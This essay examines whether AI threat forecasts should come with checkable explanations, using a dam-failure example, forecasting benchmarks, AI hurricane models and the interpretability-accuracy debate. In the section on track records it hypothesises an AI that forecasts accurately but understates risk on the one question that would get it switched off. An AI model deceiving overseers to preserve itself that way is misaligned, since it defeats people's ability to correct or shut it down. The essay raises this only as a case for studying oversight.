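# Requiring AI to explain its threat forecasts: accuracy, checkability and persuasion

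## What does it mean to require an AI to explain a threat forecast?

A threat forecast is a probability that a specified harm will occur by a specified date unless someone acts to prevent it. Intelligence analysts, epidemiologists and flood engineers have issued such forecasts for decades. AI systems now forecast many kinds of events about as accurately as the best people. If they become better than people at forecasting threats, governments and companies will need a policy on when to act on forecasts that nobody on their staff can reproduce. One option is an explanation requirement, a rule that lets people act on a forecast only if it comes with a rationale, meaning written reasons they can check.

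In a hypothetical case, an AI system that monitors dams gives a 60% chance that one of them will fail by 30 April unless its operators lower the reservoir now. The system has processed radar images, seepage readings and the records of several thousand other dams, and so far its forecasts have been better than those of the dam's engineers. The engineers look at the same data and find nothing that would lead them to 60%. They can defer to the system and open the gates, refuse to act on a judgement they cannot reproduce, or demand reasons before deciding.

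Deferring to the forecast and refusing to act on it can both be expensive. Suppose that lowering the reservoir wastes $40 million of irrigation water but prevents a collapse that would cost $2 billion. Lowering it is then worthwhile if the probability of collapse is above 2%, so refusing is a mistake if the forecast is anywhere near right. But if the system raised fifty such alarms and only one was real, acting on all of them would waste as much money in water as it saved in flood damage. Requiring reasons seems to solve this problem, provided that the reasons help the engineers tell real alarms from false ones.

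### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use for deciding what to do. If an engineer gives each of ten dams a 10% chance of failing this season and one fails, the engineer is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts couldn't help anyone choose which reservoir to lower.

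The Brier score measures more than calibration. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The engineer, who gave each of ten dams a 10% chance of failing, scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on the one that failed and 0.01 on each of the other nine, an average of 0.09. A colleague who had assigned 60% to the dam that failed and 5% to each of the others would average about 0.018. Someone who answered 50% every time would average 0.25.

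The score also rewards honesty. If an event's real probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating or playing down a danger worsens the expected score. If the reward depended on how convincing a reader found the forecast, distorting the danger would not necessarily reduce it.

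However, a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy. If the dam is still standing on 1 May, the 60% forecast scores 0.36, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would score, even though four in ten dams at that level of risk should survive.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

The usual human benchmark is the superforecaster, a term the psychologist Philip Tetlock coined for people with unusually good forecasting records. AI systems have recently matched superforecasters on several measures, though some of these measures are stronger evidence of forecasting skill than others.

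The most public result came from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. An AI won it for the first time in the summer of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Shortly before the end, AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He warned against reading too much into that count, since open tournaments are closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. His caution carries some weight because he works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

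Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, FutureEval, which sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won the summer 2026 round by 0.26 points per question, a lead statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the summer round. Only the best bots came this close, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

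A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, many of which concern one-off events. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explained that constant answers of 50% earn 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, all well short of perfect foresight. Someone who assigned 68.9% to each of a list of events that all then happened would score 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score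 of about 0.097.

Good Judgment, a company that supplies clients with superforecasters' predictions, disputes even that. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with human forecasts from July 2024. It adds that those forecasters worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters do best in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that the 2024 baseline grows less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also pointed to the large lead of Metaculus's professionals, but Wilson's figures show that this lead has almost disappeared. Its complaint about the questions matters more for threat forecasts. Databases help to answer whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, or whether July will be the warmest on record, but clients ask about emerging risks and situations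 with little data. Good Judgment has not found AI equal to its people on those questions, though it calls its sample small.

Threat forecasts pose a further difficulty because they are conditional. By definition, they predict what will happen "unless someone acts", whereas the evidence for AI skill comes mostly from unconditional questions. Scott Alexander (2026) recounts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, the AIs of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but still placed AI below top superforecasters on such questions.

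Even a good conditional forecast can mislead, because it may reflect correlation rather than causation. Operators mostly lower reservoirs behind dams that are already leaking, so dams with lowered reservoirs may fail more often than dams with full ones, and a naive forecast would make the precaution look dangerous. Forecasts of AI progress can also be unreliable. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, during the year, and AI did solve one. A single 5% event proves little, but Alexander counts it among a run of underestimates.

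Superhuman threat forecasting therefore remains a projection. People have announced it too early before. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* disputed several 2024 papers that had presented AI forecasters as matching or beating people. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts and declared the conflict of interest. Still, the gap shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in little more than a year, so institutions have a reason to settle their rules in advance.

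### What a rationale looks like today

AI forecasting companies already supply reasons with their numbers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, tried FutureSearch's system on a project to end respiratory infections, asking how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system sent several subordinate AI agents to read websites. After five minutes and $8, it answered 7% and gave four reasons and 212 sources.

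The reasons were sensible. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. Under the project's own plan, products would reach the market in five to seven years or later, which leaves little time for mass use. People may not bother to use nasal sprays regularly for a mild illness. Air-cleaning equipment is expensive, and a 2025 trial of germicidal ultraviolet light found no significant reduction in infections. The country also does not routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to show that they had halved.

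A reader can check much of this. The ultraviolet trial, for instance, comes with a link. But checking all 212 sources would take nearly eighteen hours at five minutes each. The answer also doesn't show how the four reasons lead to 7%. It describes a "conjunctive chain of requirements", meaning that several things must all go right, but the version Alexander prints gives no probability for any individual requirement. The same explanation would fit four independent requirements with a 50% chance each, which gives about 6% overall, or 60% each, which gives 13%, or 40% each, which gives less than 3%.

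The last reason has a different problem. It concerns whether anyone could verify the halving rather than whether people would catch fewer colds. Someone deciding whether to fund the project would want to assess those two questions separately.

Alexander compared the answer with Preseen's 8.8% and a human superforecaster's 5–10%, which depended on how one read the question. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may rely on the same public facts, and the outcome will not be known until 2040.

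Rationales of this kind now appear beside political forecasts as well. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents probabilities and reasoning from three companies' systems alongside estimates from experts and the Metaculus community. De Neufville argues that decision makers need this material because they can't tell from a probability alone why something is likely or what would make it less so. This argument supports publishing reasons, but an explanation requirement goes further by making acceptable reasons a condition of acting.

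### Four properties that come apart

Such a rule can achieve different things depending on which property of an explanation it selects for. An explanation is checkable if a reader less capable than the AI accepts it when it is right and spots the error when it is wrong. It is faithful if it states the reasons that produced the forecast. It is persuasive if it raises the reader's belief or reliance, whether or not the forecast is right. The forecast itself may also be true or false. A probability is true if it is close to the rate at which the harm would follow in similar cases, and false if it is far from that rate. The dam example shows how each of these properties can occur without the others.

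Suppose an AI explains its forecast for a dam with one calculation: seepage has risen by a third since January, and 6 of 100 similar dams with such a rise failed within the season, so the risk is 60%. Any engineer can see that 6 in 100 is 6%, so the explanation is checkable but persuades nobody. The forecast is false, and if the 60% really came from a pattern in the radar images, the calculation is also unfaithful, because it isn't how the AI reached that number.

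If the system instead prints the forty thousand numerical weights it used to turn the radar images into a probability, the explanation is faithful, because those weights are real causes of the forecast. But an engineer can't use them, and the forecast may still be wrong because of a faulty gauge.

An explanation that fluently compares the situation with a famous collapse and includes photographs of a crack might persuade the whole control room. But the crack may be a harmless kind that these engineers cannot tell from a dangerous one, the system may never have used the photographs, and the real risk may be 1%. In that case, the explanation's only strength is that it is persuasive. Harford remarks that experts and language models share "a talent for plausible self-justification", which does damage in cases like this.

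The opposite failure is an accurate forecast with a poor explanation. Suppose the dam really does face a 60% risk, but the only reason given is its age, which played no part in the forecast. The engineers rightly find this unconvincing, so an explanation requirement would block a sound warning. Training a model to write checkable reasons might prevent that but make its forecasts somewhat less accurate, a loss researchers call the legibility tax.

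Faithfulness matters because the written reasons for a forecast seldom fully justify the number, so the engineers are partly trusting the system's judgement. If the reasons played no role in that judgement, checking them gives the engineers little evidence about whether it was sound or when it will next fail. By contrast, mathematicians often guess a result first and find the proof afterwards, which is fine because the proof is enough to establish the result.

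Faithfulness is also hard to establish in the best-performing systems. Cassi AI's system combines the forecasts of several models and has a further model analyse their reasoning to produce the final figure, so it is unclear whose reasons a faithful rationale would report. A simpler worry is that a model may copy its forecast. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. If such a model copied the price and then wrote a page about the underlying events, the page could be accurate in every line and still unfaithful. But a rationale can also reveal copying. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, in which the AI disclosed in its rationale for one meeting that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Readers could therefore tell that the forecast added little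 to what the market already implied.

### Why a forecast is unlike a checked proof

In mathematics, people can trust an argument that none of them understands. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however eloquent the argument is. The proof may run to millions of lines, but its users only need to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, which may take a page or two of reading.

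No comparable program exists for the dam. The evidence is readings and records, and no fixed rule leads from them to 60%. Two careful analysts could weigh the same evidence and arrive at 20% and 70%. Software can check parts of the rationale, such as whether a cited reading exists or whether the arithmetic is correct. More of the rationale may become checkable because, as de Neufville points out, AI systems can ground almost every step of a forecast in explicit base rates and analysis that people would have no time to do. Someone still has to decide which past dams resemble this one and how far an unfamiliar crack should shift the base rate.

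People could score the forecast against the outcome, but only after it is too late to guide the decision. Even then, the outcome may not show whether the forecast was right. If operators lower the water behind a dam and the dam survives, it might have survived anyway. This problem limits track records in general. Before the deadline, the only available judge is a reader who forecasts less well than the system and may mistake a persuasive explanation for a checkable one.

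## Why ask for reasons instead of relying on a track record?

Weather services already use AI forecasts that come without reasons. They trust these forecasts because anyone can compare Monday's forecast for Friday with Friday's weather, and the AI systems have done well in thousands of such comparisons. A hurricane can kill as many people as a dam failure, so if a track record is enough for a hurricane warning, the dam's engineers need to justify also asking for reasons.

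### The record of AI weather models

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts in February 2025. Its older model solves the equations of atmospheric physics, while the AI model has learned from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI model's errors in medium-range forecasts, which look up to about two weeks ahead, are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics model's. For rain, the improvement amounts to half a day to a day of extra warning. The AI model also locates tropical cyclones much better, though it underestimates their strength.

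The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used AI models in its live forecasts in 2025. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared that season's forecasts with the storms' actual paths. The table gives the average distance between a storm's forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (1.85 km each), for the NHC's official forecast and Google DeepMind's AI model.

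| | Official forecast | DeepMind | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 3 days ahead | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

DeepMind's model did even better in 2026. By 6 September its five-day track error was as much as 30% below the official forecast's, according to preliminary figures (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). In October it placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall on the Florida Panhandle while conventional models were pointing to Louisiana (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Three days ahead, it had the time of landfall right to within a few hours, while the leading physics-based forecasts were at least a day late (Lowry, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show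 Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, 2026). Isaias was the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), so this is only one success, and the model's two-season record is better evidence.

Forecasters use the AI models even though, as hurricane specialist Michael Lowry told Meszaros, they don't know why the models get a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said this makes them "a little uncomfortable".

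NHC forecasters blend several models rather than passing the AI's output straight to the public, and they smooth out sudden shifts that would confuse people deciding whether to evacuate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track was the most accurate overall but jumped around, while the official track moved steadily east. The NHC also tested the AI models before using them for operational decisions, as its science officer explained in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. It requires a good record before it uses a model, while a rationale may be welcome but is not required.

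A track record can justify this much trust in hurricane forecasts because there are many of them and each can soon be checked. In 2025 the NHC scored more than 2,300 forecast positions in the two oceans, each within five days of issuing it. Every one was informative, because missing by 50 miles is better than missing by 200. Evacuating a town also doesn't change the storm's path, so forecasters can score a warning even if everybody heeds it. Forecasts of rare and preventable disasters have none of these advantages.

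### How many cases a record needs

Suppose one AI system gives each dam in a long series a 2% chance of failing within the year, and another gives each a 1% chance. If lowering a reservoir costs $40 million and a collapse would cost $3 billion, lowering it is worthwhile when the risk is above about 1.3%, so operators should lower the reservoirs only if the first system is right.

The engineers could compare the systems by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed outcomes are under one system's numbers than under the other's. Say they want a ratio of 20 to 1 before they rely on either. Each dam that fails doubles the ratio in favour of the 2% system, because 0.02/0.01 = 2. Each dam that survives multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, which lowers it by about 1%, so 68 survivals roughly cancel out one failure. If 2% is the true risk and the dams fail independently, the logarithm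 of the ratio grows on average by

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per dam. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the engineers need about 3.0/0.0039 ≈ 770 dams. If 1% is the true risk, they need about 960.

The same calculation for other pairs of forecasts, assuming the higher one is right, gives these approximate numbers:

| Forecasts compared | Cases needed | Disasters among them |
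|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 16 | 9 |
| 20% and 10% | 67 | 13 |
| 2% and 1% | 770 | 15 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 7,700 | 15 |

When a small risk falls tenfold, the number of disasters needed hardly changes, but the number of cases needed grows tenfold. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proved a similar result for comparing forecasts of extreme values, such as the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in forty. In these comparisons, the effective sample size is the number of days on which the outcome falls beyond a forecast.

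At fifty dams a year, 770 cases would take more than fifteen years. No AI system stays in service that long. ECMWF (2026) gives 12 May 2026 as the date a second version replaced its first AI model, which had been in service for less than fifteen months. Lowry told Meszaros that AI hurricane models can be ready for an update within weeks. Counting the old version's record towards the new one requires assuming that the two forecast alike.

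A short record of threat forecasts also tends to favour forecasters who understate the danger. If the true risk is 2%, a forecaster who says 1% gets a slightly better Brier score than one who says 2% on every dam that survives (by 0.0003) and a much worse one on every dam that fails (by 0.0197). The 1% forecaster therefore leads until dams start to fail, and would still be ahead after 100 dams about 40% of the time. Coelho found the same tendency in a standard statistical test for comparing forecasters, using 250 days of forecasts for stock indices. When the test favoured the less cautious forecaster by a significant margin, the ranking on the remaining days contradicted the result in 18.4% of cases, compared with 6.9% when it favoured the more cautious one.

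Institutions can at least find out in advance whether a track record could ever provide enough data to judge forecasts. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends this check to seismologists, who compare forecasts of events with a chance of around one in a thousand. Before seeing any observations, they can calculate whether they expect enough data to tell two forecasts apart.

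Large disagreements are easier to settle. If the AI system's forecast is 60% and the engineers' is 6%, and the system is right, it takes about three dams on average for the evidence to favor the system by 20 to 1. But the operators would have to leave those three dams alone and see what happens.

### When acting on the forecast hides the outcome

Operators who take a 60% warning seriously will lower the reservoir. Suppose they do this at 100 dams with that forecast, and three fail. The system may have been right, and lowering the water prevented 57 failures, or the risk may have been 3% all along, and the operators wasted $4 billion worth of water. The outcomes would be the same either way, so adding more dams to the record would not help us tell which was true.

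A threat forecast is about what will happen unless someone acts, so strictly speaking it can't be scored once someone has acted. If scorers drop those cases, the track record covers only forecasts that no one acted on, most of them forecasts of low risk. It leaves out the forecasts that led to action, which matter most.

Scoring them anyway makes things worse. A system that correctly says 60% would get a poor Brier score of 0.36 for every dam its warning saved. The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty also doesn't apply, because it assumes that the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Suppose operators lower any reservoir with a forecast above 2%, and this always prevents the collapse. For a dam with a real risk of 60%, the best-scoring forecast is just over 2%, which triggers the precaution and gets a much better score of about 0.0004. A system that learned from such scores would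 protect the dams, but operators could no longer use its forecasts to decide which reservoir to lower first.

Experimenters would normally deal with this by withholding the precaution at random. That is reasonable when the harm is small and frequent, such as a pump breaking down. But in the dam example, leaving three dams alone when each has a 60% risk of collapse would mean 1.8 expected collapses, costing $5.4 billion at $3 billion each, in addition to any deaths.

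Having reasons provides a less drastic way to learn something after a successful precaution. Once the water is down, engineers can inspect the dam. If the system gave only a number, they wouldn't know where to look, and finding nothing would prove little. If it attributed the risk to a cavity under the left end of the dam, they could drill there. A cavity would support the forecast even though the dam never failed, and solid rock would count against it.

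### Records on easier questions

An AI system can answer thousands of questions a week, so its developers could collect 770 forecasts of around 2% by asking about subjects other than dams. They might ask whether a currency will fall by 10% this month or whether a minor bill will pass. This is the best solution to the sample-size problem, and it would show whether the system's 2% forecasts come true about 2% of the time overall. The result is useful to the engineers only to the extent that skill on other kinds of questions carries over to dams. Good Judgment has objected that the public tests of AI forecasters contain too many questions that databases help to answer.

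A model's record on one kind of forecast can be a badly misleading guide to its skill at another. ECMWF's AI weather model did well at predicting where the storms of 2025 would go, but its forecasts of how strong they would become were worse than a simple guess from past averages, according to Local 10. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on 2025 data.

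A good track record can also become a less reliable guide when the input changes, even if the task stays the same. When ECMWF revised the system that estimates the current state of the atmosphere for its AI model, the model's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues. Further training on the new data removed almost all of the problem. ECMWF could spot and fix it because temperature forecasts are easy to check. The operator of a system that forecasts dam failures might not learn of a similar fault for years.

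It is less clear how well AI weather models predict events more extreme than any in their training data. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes studies that seem to conflict. One found AI models worse than physics-based models at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Another found them marginally better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Both could be right, because events in the top 5% have many precedents, unlike records. The threats that worry governments most, such as an engineered pandemic, also have few or no precedents.

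The system may also have aims that its users do not share. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) distinguishes between knowledge that developers can direct towards their own goals and knowledge that an AI can use for its goals. Suppose that training has left a system with a tendency to keep itself running. It might forecast accurately on ten thousand scored questions but understate the risk on the one question whose answer would lead people to switch it off. Its record would be identical to that of a system without this tendency. This example is hypothetical, but a longer record of the same kind would not rule it out. Asking for reasons might not rule it out either, since the system could make them up, but it would have to make claims that somebody could check.

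### What reasons could add

The simplest use of a rationale is to catch mistakes of fact. Suppose the dam system's 60% forecast rests on a sudden rise in seepage in March, when the engineers replaced the gauge. Anyone who remembers the replacement can see within a minute of reading the rationale that the new gauge may explain the rise. With only the number, they would discover the problem after a series of false alarms, if at all.

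Reasons also help people combine forecasts. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that forecasters often draw on overlapping evidence. Suppose two AI systems are forecasting whether a dam will fail, and 1% of similar dams do, which is odds of 1 to 99. Both systems have seen a satellite measurement that multiplies the odds by 10. The first has also seen a radar image that doubles them, and the second has seen a seepage reading that triples them. The first system therefore reports odds of 20 to 99, or 17%, and the second reports 30 to 99, or 23%.

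Counting the satellite measurement once gives 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, or 38%. An engineer who assumes that the two systems used separate evidence will count it twice, getting 20 × 30 = 600, or 86%. The engineer can't tell which calculation is correct from the forecasts of 17% and 23% alone, but can from a list of the evidence behind each one.

Srinivasan and colleagues generalise this to any number of experts who report in turn. They write expert *t*'s evidence as

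*X*ₜ = *V*ₜ + *W*ₜ,

where *V*ₜ is the part that earlier experts already had and *W*ₜ is the part that is new. The correct combined probability depends only on the new parts, *W*₁ to *W*ₜ. A bare forecast conveys the total but not how it divides, and a rationale conveys the division. They show that groups who share rationales reach an accurate forecast faster than groups who share only probabilities, and end up with a better one.

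The model makes the generous assumptions that a rationale accurately describes the expert's evidence and that every reader understands it. In the model, a single rationale is useless because the reader has nothing to compare it with. The model therefore supports asking several AI systems for their reasons, or asking one system for reasons that engineers can compare with their own evidence. It does not show that a single system's rationale helps readers who know nothing about dams.

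Because writing out reasons takes effort, Srinivasan and colleagues also propose a way to pay experts for them. A supervisor combines the experts' reports, and each expert earns more the more their report improves the supervisor's forecast. A bare probability would move the supervisor just as far, so experts would not bother to explain it. The supervisor therefore commits in advance to ignoring any report without a rationale. Reporting both the probability and the reasons truthfully is then an equilibrium, meaning that no expert gains by departing from it alone. This small explanation requirement is meant to get experts to reveal what they know. In its basic form, though, the scheme pays experts by the outcome, which a successful precaution hides. Srinivasan and colleagues discuss an extension for cases where no outcome is available.

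Hurricane forecasters partly avoid the problem of overlap because they know how their models work. In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett pointed out that AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors, so having both is useful. But the two are not fully independent, because ECMWF's AI forecasts start from its physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere (ECMWF, 2025). An error in that estimate could make both forecasts wrong. It is much harder to know how much evidence general-purpose AI forecasters share when they search the same websites, unless they list their evidence.

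Forecasts from crowds of people often lack a clear explanation too. Some forecasters complain that platforms publish a median probability above a jumble of comments, so readers learn what the crowd thinks but can't use it to improve their own understanding of the situation. When Good Judgment published a forecast on the origins of Covid-19 in 2024, it reported that its 50 superforecasters had used base rates, scientific evidence and the views of intelligence agencies, but it didn't say what those rates, evidence and views were. Tournaments encourage forecasters to leave out their reasoning, because they ask thirty or more questions and score only the numbers. A contestant who spends an evening writing up one forecast has less time to improve the others.

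People who act on a forecast often have their own information to add. An engineer may know that a contractor grouted the foundation last week. That should lower the 60%, perhaps by a lot, if the forecast rests on seepage through the foundation, but it is irrelevant if the forecast rests on a jammed spillway gate. The reasons also affect what to do, since a jammed gate needs a repair crew and may not require the operators to release any water.

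Finally, farmers who would lose their irrigation water may want to dispute the decision to lower the reservoir. They can hire their own engineer to challenge a claim about seepage, but they can hardly challenge a 60% forecast given without reasons. Emma Engström of the Swedish institute IFFS argues in *AI's inherent incomprehensibility is a unique flaw* that people need an explanation to accept or appeal a decision about a loan or a job. Courts have made similar points in ruling against opaque systems that score people for risk. Even if the system's record were excellent and giving reasons did not make its forecasts more accurate, the farmers would still have a claim to know why they are losing their water.

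### When accuracy is all that matters

Engström accepts that accuracy may be enough for a weather forecast, because a forecast of rain is not a decision about anyone. She still sees a drawback to relying on AI for it: people could gradually lose their understanding of how the weather works, and would learn nothing from whatever patterns the AI had found. That is a reason to keep employing meteorologists and studying the models, but hardly a reason to withhold a hurricane warning until someone can explain it.

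The same reply applies to some threats. If a system forecasts which of a city's ten thousand water pumps will break down this month, its operators will soon have a long record, and they can test the forecasts by leaving a few of the flagged pumps unserviced. Demanding a rationale for each pump would waste time and might lead them to ignore good forecasts.

Relying on a track record doesn't work as well for the dam, even if the operator cares only about accuracy. The record may contain too few failures to show whether the forecast is accurate, or the operator's own precautions may have obscured them all. Reasons are then one of the few sources of evidence available before the deadline. The quality of that evidence depends on whether the engineers can tell sound reasons from unsound ones, and on how much accuracy is lost by making the system supply them.

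## How much accuracy is lost when a forecast must fit a checkable explanation?

A rationale that an engineer can check in an afternoon has to leave out most of the evidence behind the dam system's forecast. If the operators may act only on what the rationale supports, they can't use the omitted evidence, and the forecast they act on may be less accurate than the one the system could have given with all of it.

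### The cost of a summary

Call the system's full evidence *X* and the content of its rationale *Z*. The rationale summarises the evidence, so *Z* contains nothing about the dam that is not already in *X*. Let *p* be the probability of failure given *X*, and *q* the probability given *Z* alone. As before, the expected Brier score for stating *q* is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The last term is what the full forecast would have scored. Averaging over many dams therefore gives

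expected score using *Z* = expected score using *X* + average of (*p* − *q*)².

The loss is the mean squared difference between a forecast based on a summary and one based on all the evidence. It can't be negative, so the summary-based forecast can at best be as accurate as the other. There is no loss if the summary keeps everything that affects the probability. For example, one line can replace forty pages of seepage readings if only their trend matters.

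A forecast based on the rationale also stays calibrated, because *q* is the average of *p* over all the dams that would receive the same rationale. But it gives all those dams the same probability, even when their values of *p* differ.

### Twenty weak signs

Suppose that 1% of dams like this one fail in a season, so the odds of failure are 1 to 99. The system has detected twenty minor warning signs, such as a slightly tilted survey marker, greener grass below the dam and a drain that runs longer than usual after rain. Each sign is 1.3 times as common among dams that go on to fail as among dams that survive, and the signs occur independently within each group. One sign alone raises the risk from 1% to 1.3%, which no engineer would act on. All twenty together multiply the odds by 1.3²⁰ ≈ 190, which raises them to 190 to 99, a risk of about 66%.

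If the engineers have time to check only five signs, they can confirm odds of 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 to 99, a probability of about 3.6%. Checking ten signs would raise that to 12%, and checking fifteen would raise it to 34%.

The engineers would be right to say 3.6%. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 dams will fail, and that each sign is present at 91% of those dams and 70% of the others. About 17,300 dams show the five checkable signs, and 624 of them (3.6%) will fail. Only 231 dams show all twenty signs, and 152 of them will fail. A rationale that lists the five signs is the same for all 17,300 dams, so it can't distinguish the 231 that show all twenty.

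The table shows the results if operators lower every reservoir with a risk of collapse above 2%. This is the break-even point when lowering the water costs $40 million and a collapse costs $2 billion.

| Basis of the forecast | Reservoirs lowered | Failures prevented, out of 1,000 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty signs | 11,500 | 901 | 0.0078 |
| Five checkable signs | 17,300 | 624 | 0.0097 |
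| The 1% base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 |

With only five signs, the operators waste more water and still miss almost four times as many failures. The Brier scores look similar because most dams are safe and every method gives them a low risk, but five of the twenty signs give only about 7% of the improvement over the base rate that all twenty give.

### Reporting only the combined weight

The system could try to avoid this loss by listing the five checkable signs and adding that the other fifteen together multiply the odds by 51. The engineers can multiply 3.7 by 51 and confirm that this gives about 66%. The rationale fits on a page and loses no accuracy. But most of the case for lowering the reservoir then rests on the 51, which the engineers have to take on trust, just as they would have had to trust the 66%.

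That number also depends heavily on its assumptions. If each of the fifteen signs is only 1.1 times as common at dams that fail as at dams that don't, together they multiply the odds by about 4, and the risk is 14%. Nobody can tell by looking at a tilted survey marker whether the right figure for such tilts is 1.1 or 1.3. Overlap between the signs would matter even more. If one wet winter caused all fifteen, they might deserve little more weight than one sign, and the risk would be under 5%.

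Data-entry errors add to the problem. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score uses more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error.

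Engineers could pick three of the fifteen signs at random and inspect them. This would expose a system that invents signs, but it wouldn't reveal that the signs overlap. Engineers could also look up how often dams with a reported factor of about 50 went on to fail. That would test the number properly, but it again requires a track record, and there may be too few failures to provide one.

### Do interpretable models predict worse?

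Machine-learning researchers have long argued about a closely related question, whether interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow, such as a short list of rules, while a black box is too complicated for that. Many researchers assume that interpretable models must be less accurate, but Rudin calls this a myth, particularly for what she calls structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of arrests.

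Rudin's best-known example is a model that replaces the 130 factors of COMPAS with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this does not show that the three rules can match the best black box. But Rudin adds that interpretable models predict reoffending about as accurately as standard machine-learning methods do. Perhaps age and criminal record contain nearly all the usable information, in which case simple rules based on them lose almost no accuracy.

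Rudin also argues that interpretability can make forecasts better. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these improved the forecasts significantly. The formula for the accuracy lost to a summary leaves out this benefit because it treats the evidence as fixed. If a rationale shows engineers that a reading came from a faulty gauge, they can replace the gauge and run the forecast again.

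Other comparisons mostly support her view of tabular data. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an interpretable model of heart risk scored 0.8430, and the best of the more complex models scored 0.8440. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which black boxes were more accurate only by a limited margin. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues cite another comparison as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their own benchmark covers 216 datasets but compares interpretable models only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing one.

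Researchers who work with less tidy data are more doubtful. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who expect a trade-off "generically" when they use neural networks. It also notes that building an interpretable model as accurate as a black box takes a lot of specialist work. According to the 2019 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the trade-off arises when the pattern to be learned is complex and there is enough varied data to learn it.

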